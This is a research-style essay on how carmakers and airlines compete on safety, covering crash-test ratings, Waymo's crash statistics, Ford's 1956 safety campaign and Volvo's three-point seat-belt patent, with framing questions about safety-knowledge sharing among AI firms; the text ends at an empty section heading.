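# Safety as a competitive differentiator in aviation and automobiles, and what it suggests for AI firms

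## What does it mean to compete on safety?

Safety differentiation is the attempt to win customers by being, or seeming, safer than one's rivals. Carmakers do this openly. In a January 14 press release, *All-new electric CLA is the safest car tested in 2025* (2026), Mercedes-Benz announced that its new electric car had earned five stars from Euro NCAP and had come out ahead of every other car tested in 2025. Euro NCAP is an association of European transport ministries, automobile clubs and insurers that crash-tests new models. The next day smart (2026), another car brand, advertised its own model as the safest large SUV in the same programme.

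Airlines almost never claim to be safer than their rivals. The transport economist Savage observes in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that they usually do not even allude to how their safety records compare. They do advertise that flying has become safer over the decades, or that it is safer than going by road, but those claims apply to the whole industry. Safety is arguably the quality of air travel that matters most, so passenger indifference cannot explain the silence. Part of the explanation is that airlines and carmakers differ in what they can show customers.

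### Features, records and claims

A firm can compete on a visible safety feature, its safety record, or a claim about its practices. Outsiders can check some of these much more easily than others.

Visible features include seat belts, airbags and crumple zones, which buyers can see or find in the car's specification. It is harder for buyers to know how well these features work. Crash-test ratings, the scores that bodies such as Euro NCAP publish for car models after standard tests, help them judge. The top score no longer sets a car apart. In one batch of 23 models in November 2025, 18 got five stars, and Euro NCAP pointed buyers to the percentage scores underneath. Selling a visible feature also gives competitors some of what the firm knows, because they can buy the car, take it apart and learn how the feature works.

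A safety record is a firm's or product's rate of accidents and incidents, such as crashes per million miles or per flight. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, competes on its safety record. Up to March 2026, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver, with 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas. Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that the distance had reached 271 million miles by September, and that Waymo claimed 841 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

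Such figures depend on many choices. Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report to the police. It also weights the human figures towards the districts where its own cars drive most. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published its own analysis in July 2026. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That supports Waymo's general case, but the two analyses differ by city. Waymo's figures show the largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, about 90%. The institute found a reduction of 35% there, far below Phoenix (76%) and Los Angeles (71%), according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate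 for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Outsiders can check a company's safety record, but the result depends on which crashes, miles and human drivers they count.

A claim about practices concerns how the firm works, such as how it trains its pilots, tests its software, or decides that a product is ready. On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, cars without a conventional steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. It certified that they complied with all applicable federal safety standards. The same day, the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into the process and technical data behind that certification. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) explains that one issue is how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to such a car.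 The regulator asked Tesla 21 questions. Tesla answered, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found no information in the public version of the reply. The regulator may therefore be able to judge Tesla's claim, but passengers have no way to check it.

### Why buyers find safety hard to judge

To choose sensibly between two airlines, a passenger would need to know how much their risks differ. Savage sets the choice out as follows. Let *S* be the chance that a flight passes without a crash, *p* the fare, *v* the value of the trip to the passenger, and *θ* the loss, in money terms, that the passenger attaches to being in a crash. The flight is then worth

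*v* − *θ*(1 − *S*) − *p*

and the passenger is indifferent between a safer airline H and a less safe airline L when

*θ* = (*p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>L</sub>) / (*S*<sub>H</sub> − *S*<sub>L</sub>).

Anyone with a higher *θ* than this should take the safer airline. Passengers can see the fares when they book, but they can't see the difference in safety, which is minute. Savage cites an estimate by Arnold Barnett, from data for 2000 to 2007, that the risk of death on an airline from a traditional first-world country was about 1 in 14 million per flight. Someone who took one such flight every day could expect to go about 38,000 years before a fatal one. If a rival airline were twice as dangerous, at 1 in 7 million, no passenger could tell from experience which of the two was safer. By the formula, a passenger who puts the loss from a crash at $14 million should be willing to pay up to $1 more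 for the safer airline.

Statisticians do only a little better. Barnett could tell first-world airlines apart from those of the least safe group of countries, where the risk was about 1 in 800,000, but found no significant differences among airlines within a group. Comparing safety records requires either enough events or a large enough gap. Waymo's record has both. Its 34 crashes in which an airbag went off, over 71.1 million miles, were enough to establish a reduction of about 71% compared with human drivers. If two airlines have each gone ten years without a fatal crash, their fatal crash records for that period can't show which is safer.

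The crashes that do happen are also hard to interpret. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, point out that reports of crashes are the only definitive information passengers get about an airline, and that crashes seem to strike airlines at random. Many result from a bizarre series of circumstances, so it is unclear whether to blame the airline, the weather or bad luck. Psychologists have also found that people overestimate rare and dramatic causes of death, which may make them afraid of flying but does not help them pick an airline.

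Airlines do not generally publish how they train staff or maintain aircraft, and Savage adds that the link between such efforts and actual safety is "a mystery even to safety professionals". The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences against accidents to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. An airline can therefore remove one of these defences to save money and still fly for years without an accident. Savage doubts that an airline can definitively measure even its own safety, though it is better placed to do so than its passengers.

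The economist George Akerlof described in 1970 how sellers can stop supplying good products when buyers cannot tell them from bad ones and so will not pay extra for them. Even an airline whose passengers knew nothing about safety would spend something on prevention, because a crash costs it an aircraft, compensation and higher insurance premiums. It would spend up to the point where another dollar saves only a dollar of expected crash costs. Akerlof's reasoning implies that every airline would fall to that minimum. This does not seem to have happened, and Savage suggests that passengers who cannot rank ordinary airlines can still recognise a notorious one and avoid it. Moses and Savage mention another possible explanation, from economic models in which firms choose more safety to build a reputation.

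### Marketing safety and withholding safety knowledge

Whether to advertise safety and whether to share safety knowledge with rivals are separate decisions. Safety knowledge here means what a firm knows about how its products fail and how to prevent those failures. A firm can do both, either one, or neither. Advertising safety doesn't require a firm to keep its knowledge to itself, and staying quiet about safety doesn't imply that a firm has something to hide.

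| | Shares safety knowledge | Withholds safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Advertises safety** | Waymo, which promotes its crash record and lets anyone download the data | Tesla, which vouches for the Cybercab and keeps its supporting answers out of public view |
| **Stays silent about safety** | Mainstream airlines, which avoid comparing records in public but pool incident reports | An airline that quietly cuts maintenance while passing for an ordinary one |

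The examples do not fit the table neatly. Waymo shares its safety outcomes and its methods for measuring them, but rivals cannot learn how to build a better driving system from a crash rate. Volvo is the more famous case of a firm that both competed on safety and shared its work. It built its brand on safety and let other carmakers use its patent on the three-point seat belt. Tesla's certification is a legal step as well as a message to the public, so it is not ordinary advertising.

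Tesla is not the only company that withholds such information. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of self-driving-car companies who work with records of crashes and near-crashes. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private and as a competitive advantage, and sharing it was difficult even between teams in the same company. Twelve interviews are too few to represent the industry, but these employees handle the data themselves.

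In economic theory, an airline may cut maintenance without telling its passengers, which Savage calls cheating. It saves money at once and still charges the normal fare, while any resulting crashes happen at random and perhaps years later. The temptation should be strongest for a firm close to bankruptcy, but the evidence for that is mixed. Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that a fall in profitability from the average to one standard deviation below it was associated with a 7.5% higher accident rate. The link held only for small and middle-sized airlines. A study of 120 Canadian airlines found that higher profit margins were associated with more accidents among the smaller ones, although airlines whose debts exceeded their assets had worse safety. None of these findings directly shows an airline cheating, and poor safety may cause poor finances as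 well as the other way round.

### Patents and trade secrets

What a firm can give away depends on how the law protects its knowledge. JD Supra's *Distinctions between Patents and Trade Secrets* explains that a patent owner may keep others from using an invention for a limited time, typically 20 years from the filing date, in exchange for sharing the knowledge needed to use it.

A trade secret involves no such exchange. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) lists three conditions in its guide: the information must not be generally known in the trade, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. No office registers trade secrets, and the protection has no fixed term but lasts until the information gets out.

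Trade secret protection is also weaker than a patent while it lasts. Unlike a patent holder, the holder of a trade secret cannot stop a competitor who invents the same thing independently or, in general, one who buys the product and works out the secret by taking it apart. The law forbids only dishonest ways of obtaining the secret, such as breach of confidence. This gives firms a reason to patent what a competitor could learn by examining the product, as with a seat belt, and to keep secret what happens on their own premises.

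Sharing works differently for patents and trade secrets. Once a patent application is published, competitors can read how the invention works, but they lack permission to use it. An open patent lets them use the invention without charge and reveals nothing new. Publishing a trade secret ends its protection for good. A firm can instead share the secret with selected partners under a confidentiality agreement, but WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that the agreement has to come first, because the other party must see the secret to judge what it is worth.

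Much safety knowledge is the kind that firms keep secret. Crash data, near-misses and disappointing test results mostly can't be patented because they aren't inventions, but they can be trade secrets. WIPO includes "negative" information, the knowledge of what failed, because it can save a competitor the time and money of failing in the same way. This is also what a safety engineer at another company would most like to know. When *The Washington Post* sued the American regulator for fuller records of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Tesla objected that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, as The Drive reported. Sandhaus and colleagues give a technical reason to take this worry seriously, since a company's crash dataset carries traces of the machine-learning models and infrastructure it uses to improve its cars. While opening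 a patent can cost a firm royalties, opening a crash database can permanently expose its secrets.

### The question for AI firms

Frontier AI firms, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They too compete for a reputation for safety, and they can keep much of what they learn about how their models fail as a trade secret. If one firm finds a danger, or a way to prevent it, the others may need to know.

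The question to ask of the evidence from cars and aircraft is therefore whether rivals learn more or less about safety from each other when they compete on safety reputation. They could learn more, because a firm that wants the public to believe its claims has to show some evidence, which competitors can also read. But knowledge that makes a product safer is worth more to a firm while its competitors lack it, so firms could also share less. Both effects may operate in the same firm, which might publish how often its product fails but not what it has learned about why.

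## Does safety sell cars, and what did crash-test ratings change?

For decades, American car executives held that safety could not win customers. Their main evidence was a single Ford advertising campaign that ran for a few months in 1955 and 1956. Figures from that period do not support their view, and carmakers now routinely advertise safety. Crash-test ratings probably helped, because they gave buyers a comparison that did not come from the seller.

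### Ford's 1956 campaign

Ford marketed its 1956 models on a safety package it called Lifeguard Design. Every car came with door latches that were less likely to spring open in a crash, a steering wheel with a recessed hub that gave way gradually on impact, and a mirror with a plastic backing to hold broken glass. Buyers could pay extra for seat belts and for padding on the instrument panel and sun visors. According to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for NHTSA, the padding cost $16, and the padding and belts together cost $25.

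Ford drew some of its thinking from researchers at Cornell University, who had collected detailed crash reports from police and doctors. They found that people thrown out of a car ran more than twice the risk of significant injury, though many drivers believed that being thrown clear would save them. When Ford offered to pay for more of this work, the project's director refused because money from a single carmaker might make the results look biased. Ford's safety engineer then brought in Chrysler, and the two companies gave $600,000 between 1955 and 1957, half the project's budget. General Motors (GM) declined to contribute. Ford was competing on safety while helping to fund research that its rivals could use.

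Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it for safety. It sent dealers brochures that compared pictures of crashed Fords and Chevrolets. A month after the launch, almost 60% of car owners in a national survey understood what the safety features were for and associated them with Ford. But from late December Chevrolet, a GM brand and Ford's main rival, pulled ahead. In late January Ford's management ordered its publicists to play down safety in favour of styling and performance, and by late summer the advertisements did not mention safety.

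Many in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford museum's page *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*. Executives could also point to Nash, a smaller carmaker that had put seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used.

Ford's sales do not support that conclusion. The table gives each company's share of new car registrations in the United States, from figures Ronan collected.

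| | 1954 | 1955 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | 50.7 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Ford | 30.9 | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| Chrysler | 12.9 | 16.8 | 15.5 |

In 1956, Ford's factory sales of passenger cars fell by 25.5%, slightly less than the industry's 26.6%. Chevrolet outsold Ford, but it had restyled its cars while Ford had hardly changed its own since 1955. Some officials in the Ford division that ran the safety campaign thought it had sold about 200,000 more cars than they would otherwise have expected, but nobody can check their estimate. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* takes the more modest view that Ford neither gained nor lost volume against Chevrolet.

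The number of buyers who ordered the options is better evidence of demand. Ford reported that 45% of its 1956 buyers ordered the padding, compared with 25% for automatic transmission in its first year, 6% for tinted glass and 4% for power steering. The comparison favors the padding, which cost $16, far less than an automatic transmission. Ford also said that one buyer in seven ordered seat belts, though another count puts the figure at 11.2%. The share across the industry was probably 5 to 7%. Demand for belts may have been higher than these figures suggest. Robert McNamara, the Ford vice-president behind the campaign, told Congress that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month, and could not keep its dealers stocked.

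When Ford asked its 1956 customers why they had bought the car, 14% named safety as their most important reason. Safety advertising evidently did not ruin Ford's sales that year, but most buyers chose the car mainly for other reasons.

Ford may also have given way to pressure. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader wrote that a GM executive phoned Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to object to the campaign. GM argued that talk of collisions would put people off driving and hurt every carmaker. Nader was a fierce critic of GM, but his account fits what GM was doing elsewhere. A GM engineer chaired an industry committee that concluded in 1955 that it would be "unethical" to recommend seat belts before more was known about them. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's report, and the industry never published it.

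The campaign did push GM to offer seat belts, which it had earlier said it would not do. But a rival could copy the feature without matching its quality. In 1956 the magazine publisher Consumers Union had 39 brands of belt tested, and 26 fell short of minimum standards. Buckles broke, stitching tore and floor brackets ruptured. The failures included belts that buyers could order with a new Chevrolet, Pontiac, Studebaker or Packard.

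### The 1966 law and Chrysler's airbags

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave the federal government power to set safety standards for all new cars. Seat belts soon became compulsory equipment, so a carmaker could no longer stand out by offering them. Ronan argues that Ford's retreat had delayed action by about ten years and that 200,000 people died as a result. That figure is surely too high, because it is Ford's own estimate that belts could save 20,000 people a year, multiplied by ten as if everyone would have worn them.

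Chrysler tested the market again around 1990. By then American rules required automatic protection for people in the front seats, and carmakers could comply with either airbags or self-fastening seat belts. Many chose the belts, which were cheaper. Chrysler made a driver's airbag standard in all the cars it built in the United States, and its chairman, Lee Iacocca, who had long opposed airbags, promoted them in its advertisements. Rivals also moved toward airbags, and in 1991 Congress passed a law that would make them compulsory.

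It is hard to say how many customers the airbags won. Every carmaker had to add some form of automatic protection at about the same time, and many drivers disliked automatic belts, so airbags may have sold partly because they were less of a nuisance. Still, one of America's three largest carmakers was now paying to advertise something the industry had dismissed.

### How a crash becomes a rating

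NHTSA began publishing crash-test results for individual models in 1979, under its New Car Assessment Program. The agency crashed cars into a fixed barrier at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than the legally required test. It added star ratings in the 1990s. NHTSA sets the tests and chooses the cars, favouring the best-selling models, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. A car now goes through one frontal crash, two side crashes and an assessment of how easily it rolls over, according to NHTSA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issues statement*.

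Sensors in the crash dummies record the forces on parts of the body, and NHTSA converts each reading into a probability of serious injury. For the frontal crash it combines the risks to the head, neck, chest and thigh:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>head</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>neck</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>chest</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>thigh</sub>)

*P* is the chance of at least one serious injury, on the assumption that the four risks are independent. If they are 4%, 2%, 3% and 1%, *P* comes to about 9.7%. NHTSA divides this by a baseline risk of 15%, which gives a relative risk of 0.64. Any score below 0.67 earns five stars, and a score from 0.67 up to 1 earns four. The overall score is a weighted average of the relative risks in the three kinds of crash:

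overall score = (5/12) × frontal + (4/12) × side + (3/12) × rollover

The same cut-offs convert this score into the overall star rating, so a car that scores just under 0.67 gets the same five stars as one that scores 0.4.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) crashes only part of a car's front into a barrier, which concentrates the force on a smaller area. It considers how well the passenger compartment holds its shape, what the dummies' sensors record, and whether the belts and airbags keep the dummies in place. It then grades the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

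According to The AA, a British motoring organisation, Euro NCAP began with two crash tests. In one, 40% of the car's front hit an aluminium honeycomb barrier at 40 mph. In the other, a trolley hit the driver's door at 30 mph. Testers combined the results into a score of up to four stars, and later added a fifth. Euro NCAP now gives percentage scores in several areas, including how well the car avoids crashes. A car needs a minimum score in each area to earn five stars, so a very strong body cannot make up for poor emergency braking.

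| | US government | IIHS | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | 1979 | 1995 | 1997 |
| Part of the front that hits the barrier | All of it | 40% or 25% | 40% in the original test |
| Published result | One to five stars | Good, acceptable, marginal or poor | Up to five stars, with percentages |

### Carmakers' first reactions to Euro NCAP

European carmakers already had to pass crash tests by law, but nobody published the results, so buyers could not compare cars. On 4 February 1997 Euro NCAP released scores for seven small cars. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* reports that the British and Swedish governments backed the programme, along with motoring and consumer organisations. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars out of four, while the Rover 100, a popular British model, got one.

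Carmakers attacked Euro NCAP's tests, saying that a car would have to be built like a battering ram to pass and that four stars were impossible, according to The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017). Five months later, the Volvo S40 got four stars. Other four-star cars followed steadily after July 1997, according to the European Commission, and the Renault Laguna earned the first five-star rating in 2001. Critics then suggested that the requirements were too severe for the smallest cars, until the Renault Modus, a small car, got five stars in 2004.

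Volvo's result proved that carmakers could meet the standard, which a government committee would have found difficult to prove. Volvo also had a commercial reason to prove it. Rivals could learn from the result that their objection was wrong, even without access to Volvo's drawings.

### Do ratings change what people buy?

The Rover 100 is the best-known case of a crash-test rating hurting a car's sales. Sales collapsed, and Rover withdrew the model about six months after the results came out, according to the car magazine Evo. But the case is hard to generalise from. The Rover was an old design, descended from a car that went on sale in 1980, and was near the end of its production life anyway. Competitors from Fiat, Nissan, Vauxhall and Renault got only two stars and stayed on the market. Buyers may avoid a car with a disastrous score but pay little attention to the difference between two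 stars and three.

Surveys suggest that buyers care about ratings more than that. Koppel, Charlton, Fildes and colleagues (2008) surveyed recent new-car buyers in Sweden and Spain for *How Important Is Vehicle Safety in the New Vehicle Purchase Process?* The buyers tended to rank safety factors, including Euro NCAP results, above price and reliability. But people may give the answer that sounds responsible, and those who say safety matters may not pay more for it. To measure the effect of an extra star, a researcher would have to track sales of similar cars before and after new ratings appeared, and account for price, advertising and design, all of which carmakers often change when they launch a better-rated model.

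It is easier to show that ratings influence carmakers. In 2012, the IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which only a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier, as when a car clips a tree or a utility pole. By the middle of 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Smaller improvements can also affect an award. The 2027 Kia Telluride qualifies for an IIHS award only if it was built after June 2026, because earlier ones had worse headlights, according to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026). Carmakers probably make these changes because they expect customers, dealers or journalists to notice.

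### Do higher-rated cars protect people better?

*How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002), a study by researchers in Sweden, compared Euro NCAP's laboratory results with injuries on the road. Because cars crash at different speeds and in different ways, the study looked at crashes between two cars, so that each car served as a comparison for the other.

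Take all crashes between a highly rated car and some other car. Let *a* be the number in which both drivers were injured, *b* the number in which only the driver of the highly rated car was, and *c* the number in which only the other driver was. The relative risk of injury in the highly rated cars is

*R* = (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *c*)

Suppose that *a* is 40, *b* is 60 and *c* is 100. Then *R* is 100/140, or 0.71, which means drivers of the highly rated cars were injured 29% less often in the same set of crashes. The researchers also had to adjust for weight, because a heavy car protects its own occupants partly by putting those in a lighter car at greater risk.

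Lie and Tingvall found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating, measured by serious and fatal injuries. Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall repeated the study with newer cars in *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data* (2010). They found that five-star cars had a 10% lower risk of any injury than two-star cars (±2.5 percentage points), a 23% lower risk of serious or fatal injury (±8), and a 68% lower risk of death (±32).

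The pattern makes sense, since engineers design cars for these tests to prevent severe injuries rather than bruises. The estimate for deaths is very uncertain, and the true reduction could be anywhere from about a third to nearly 100%. Five-star cars were also newer on average, so some of the benefit may come from improvements that the tests did not measure. Tingvall had chaired Euro NCAP, so confirmation from other researchers would be useful, though the method leaves fairly little room for a researcher's preferences to affect the results. The results compare groups of cars, so they do not show that any particular five-star model is safer than a particular four-star one.

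### Designing for the test

A carmaker that knows how testers will crash its car can strengthen it for that crash only. The IIHS checked for this in 2016. Its small overlap test had always struck the driver's side, because a car always has a driver but may not have a passenger. Engineers crashed seven small SUVs with good ratings in that test at 40 mph on the passenger's side.

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
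|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The RAV4's structure was pushed in 13 inches more on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and its door came open. The Rogue's was pushed in 10 inches more, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. Of the seven vehicles, only these two looked different on the left and right when engineers removed the bumper covers. The Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides, but they also held up much worse on the passenger's side.

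The tests covered only seven models from one class of vehicle, so they can't show how common the problem was across the industry. Not every lower grade was evidence of a fix made to only one side, either. The Encore's structure performed almost identically on both sides, and it lost marks because the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags. For the Tucson and the CR-V, the differences were small enough to be normal variation between tests.

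Toyota said that after the RAV4 received a poor rating in 2013, it improved the driver's side at once rather than wait until it could re-engineer both sides, according to *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show*, a news report from the time. The IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more cars quickly. By that standard, the partial repair was a reasonable first step, but passengers had no way to know that the good rating did not cover their seat. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

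The engineers also crashed the CR-V and the RAV4 on the passenger's side in the older test, in which 40% of the front hits the barrier, and both cars did well. Countries that drive on the left run similar tests with the driver on the other side, so a carmaker that sells the same model worldwide has to strengthen both sides. Only the IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it had tested only the driver's side. This is good evidence that carmakers were responding to what testers measured.

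The institute responded by introducing passenger-side ratings in 2017, as Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* recounts, and in a later round five of seven small SUVs got the top grade. The two rounds covered different models, so comparing them doesn't measure the improvement exactly. A test that carmakers can study in advance will always leave out some crashes, so a testing body has to keep looking for the ones that matter.

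### Claims that go beyond the evidence

In a notorious example of a carmaker inventing its own test, a 1990 Volvo advertisement showed a monster truck driving over a row of cars and crushing every one except a Volvo. Investigators for the Texas attorney general found that the production crew had reinforced the Volvo and weakened the roof supports of its rivals. Volvo withdrew the advertisement, published corrections and paid the state $316,250 to cover the investigation. The following year, Volvo and its advertising agency each paid $150,000 to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. Volvo was already famous for safety, and for letting rivals use its seat-belt patent, when the advertisement ran, so viewers had good reason to believe it but no way to check it.

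In 2013 Tesla's Model S earned five stars in every category of NHTSA's safety tests. Tesla announced that the car had achieved "a new combined record of 5.4 stars", a figure it derived from the overall score that NHTSA gives to manufacturers. Lower scores are better, and a score below 0.67 earns five stars. The Model S scored 0.42, compared with 0.50 for a Buick Verano and 0.53 for a Cadillac ATS. NHTSA replied that it does not rate cars beyond five stars or rank cars that have the same number of stars.

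Tesla had a point, because cars with the same star rating could have different scores. Of the 130 models from 2013 that NHTSA had tested, 75 had five stars overall, according to Gardner Web's *Tesla EV Rated Safest Among 130 Cars Tested by NHTSA*. But as Clarence Ditlow, who ran the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, pointed out in Chang's *Agency Pushes Back on Tesla 5.4 Star Safety Rating Claim* (2013), the best test score does not make a car the safest on the road.

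Tesla revived the argument in October 2018 by saying that the Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any car NHTSA had ever tested. The Drive's *NHTSA Wants Tesla to Stop Telling Customers ‘Misleading’ Safety Information* reports that NHTSA's lawyers objected that Tesla was comparing cars of very different weights. A car that hits a fixed barrier absorbs only the energy of its own motion, much as it would in a head-on collision with an identical car. When cars of different weights collide, the lighter one changes speed more. NHTSA therefore considers frontal crash results comparable only between cars whose weights are within 250 pounds of each other.

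NHTSA had already described the word "safest" as misleading in its advertising guidelines, and its chief counsel, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that Tesla's disregard for them might give it an "unfair market advantage", the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. Morrison now runs the agency. NHTSA asked Tesla to stop claiming that the Model 3 was the safest vehicle ever tested, and referred the matter to the FTC. Tesla refused, arguing that 40% of cars now had five stars and that buyers needed help telling them apart, according to CBS News' *Feds Demanded Tesla To Stop Claiming Model 3 Safest Vehicle Ever Tested*. The claim was still on Tesla's website the following summer.

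When a regulator lets most cars earn its top grade, people want finer distinctions, and carmakers will supply them if nobody else does. Euro NCAP's percentage scores provide some of those distinctions, but they support a carmaker's claim that its model is the "safest" only for the crashes and equipment that Euro NCAP tested.

### American and European ratings in 2026

Euro NCAP introduced stricter tests in 2026. What Car?'s *First cars to tackle stricter Euro NCAP safety tests awarded five-star ratings* calls the change Euro NCAP's most significant update in 30 years. The first two cars tested under the new rules both got five stars. In September, *Euro NCAP 2026 crash test results have been published* (Alexandrova, 2026) reported the same score for three Chinese models, the Aion UT, Geely E2 and Leapmotor B05. Carmakers knew the rules in advance and could prepare, so ratings from a tougher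 test may not distinguish cars from one another for long.

The new rules also cover features that have little to do with a car's strength. Euro NCAP now gives credit for physical controls, reasoning that a driver searching a touchscreen is not watching the road. The Audi Q7 got full marks for its buttons and the XPENG X9 only 20%, according to iMagazine's *Fizyczne przyciski wracają do łask. Euro NCAP punktuje obsługę kluczowych funkcji* (2026). Euro NCAP's plans for the years up to 2035 include driverless taxis.

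The American programme has moved more slowly. In late 2024, NHTSA decided to add a pedestrian test and four driver-assistance technologies, including automatic braking for pedestrians, starting with 2026 models. In September 2025, it delayed the changes by a year after a group representing nearly all major carmakers asked for more time (Claims Journal, 2025). The carmakers therefore influenced when buyers would see the results, although they did not choose the tests.

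The first pedestrian test results came out on 18 September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, 102 models from ten manufacturers met the new criteria, which cover injuries to the head, hips, legs and knees. Buyers see only whether a car passed, failed or was "not submitted", so a carmaker gets no credit for doing much better than the minimum. NHTSA has also proposed delaying its updated overall ratings by another two years, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests*.

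### What rivals learn from a rating

Rating bodies publish their test methods, so other bodies can adopt them. NHTSA (2024) took most of its pedestrian test from Euro NCAP, including the injury limits. Carmakers can also run the tests themselves before a car goes on sale. They can see their competitors' scores, so a company with a weak result knows that a better one is possible and roughly how far behind it is.

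Carmakers can't tell from a crash-test score how a competitor achieved it. IIHS researchers found that the most common change carmakers made to prepare for the small overlap test was strengthening the passenger compartment. A manufacturer might use a different material or add a few millimetres of thickness, and neither change is visible from looking at the car. A competitor that takes the car apart can measure the steel, but it won't find the computer simulations behind the design or the earlier versions that failed, so a carmaker can advertise its star rating and still keep that work secret.

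## What did Volvo give away when it opened its seat-belt patent?

Carmakers usually keep the engineering behind a good safety score to themselves. Volvo's three-point seat belt is the best-known exception. Volvo patented the design, let rivals use it for free, and still tells customers that it did. The invention and the patent are well documented, but the accounts of Volvo's decision to share the design come from decades later and give different dates for it.

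### Bohlin's belt

Vattenfall, Sweden's state power company, did much of the country's early work on seat belts because it wanted to protect staff who travelled by car. According to Vattenfall, the carmakers it approached showed little interest because they thought belts would frighten motorists. So two Vattenfall engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman, designed one, a single strap that ran diagonally across the chest. Volvo was selling a belt of this kind as an accessory by 1957.

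Volvo's accident investigators soon found that the diagonal belt did not reliably keep people inside the car when a door flew open, and that people could slide down underneath it. In 1958 Volvo's president, Gunnar Engellau, hired Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab, and asked him to design a better belt.

The design Volvo gave away owed something to Vattenfall, a state-owned company. Vattenfall maintains that Volvo based its 1959 belt on Vattenfall's research, and *Refinements of Restraint System Design* (Bohlin, 1981) credits Odelgard and Weman with laying the base for later work.

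Volvo applied for a Swedish patent on 29 August 1958 and an American one on 17 August 1959. The United States granted the patent, number 3,043,625, on 10 July 1962. In the American patent, *Safety belt*, Bohlin first explained the faults of existing belts that combined a chest strap and a hip strap. These belts pressed down on the spine and put much of the load on the back of the seat, which could bend forward or come loose.

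Bohlin's belt passed the load to the car itself through three mountings. One was on the car's body, behind the wearer's shoulder and to one side, and the other two were on the floor, one on each side of the seat. The strap ran from the shoulder mounting across the chest to the floor mounting on the far side, passed through a hoop there, and came back across the hips to the other floor mounting. The wearer could fasten and release it with one hand.

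The patent has two claims. The first covers a belt combining the three mountings, a chest strap and hip strap that form a continuous sling, and a fastening that anchors their meeting point to the floor mounting. The second adds that the sling is a single length of strap that slides through the fastening. Volvo could not claim the general idea of joining a lap belt to a shoulder belt, because Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven had received an American patent for such a belt in 1955. Bohlin's patent lists theirs among its references.

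Bohlin's belt differed from the Griswold type mainly in where the straps met. In a Griswold-type belt, they meet at a buckle near the abdomen, and a short extra strap connects the buckle to the floor, forming a Y. In Bohlin's, they meet at the mounting, low beside the seat, and form a V. During a crash, the chest strap of a Y-shaped belt can pull the buckle up and drag the lap strap off the pelvis into the soft abdomen. The low, fixed junction of the V prevents this.

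Bohlin blamed the Y-shaped belt for the serious abdominal injuries that other researchers had reported. He estimated that Volvo had investigated about 50,000 accidents since 1959, roughly half of them with belts in use, and had found few or no abdominal injuries, all of them minor. Bohlin was a Volvo engineer describing his own company's belt, but the Swedish authorities later took the same view of the Y-shaped belt.

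### When and why did Volvo open the patent?

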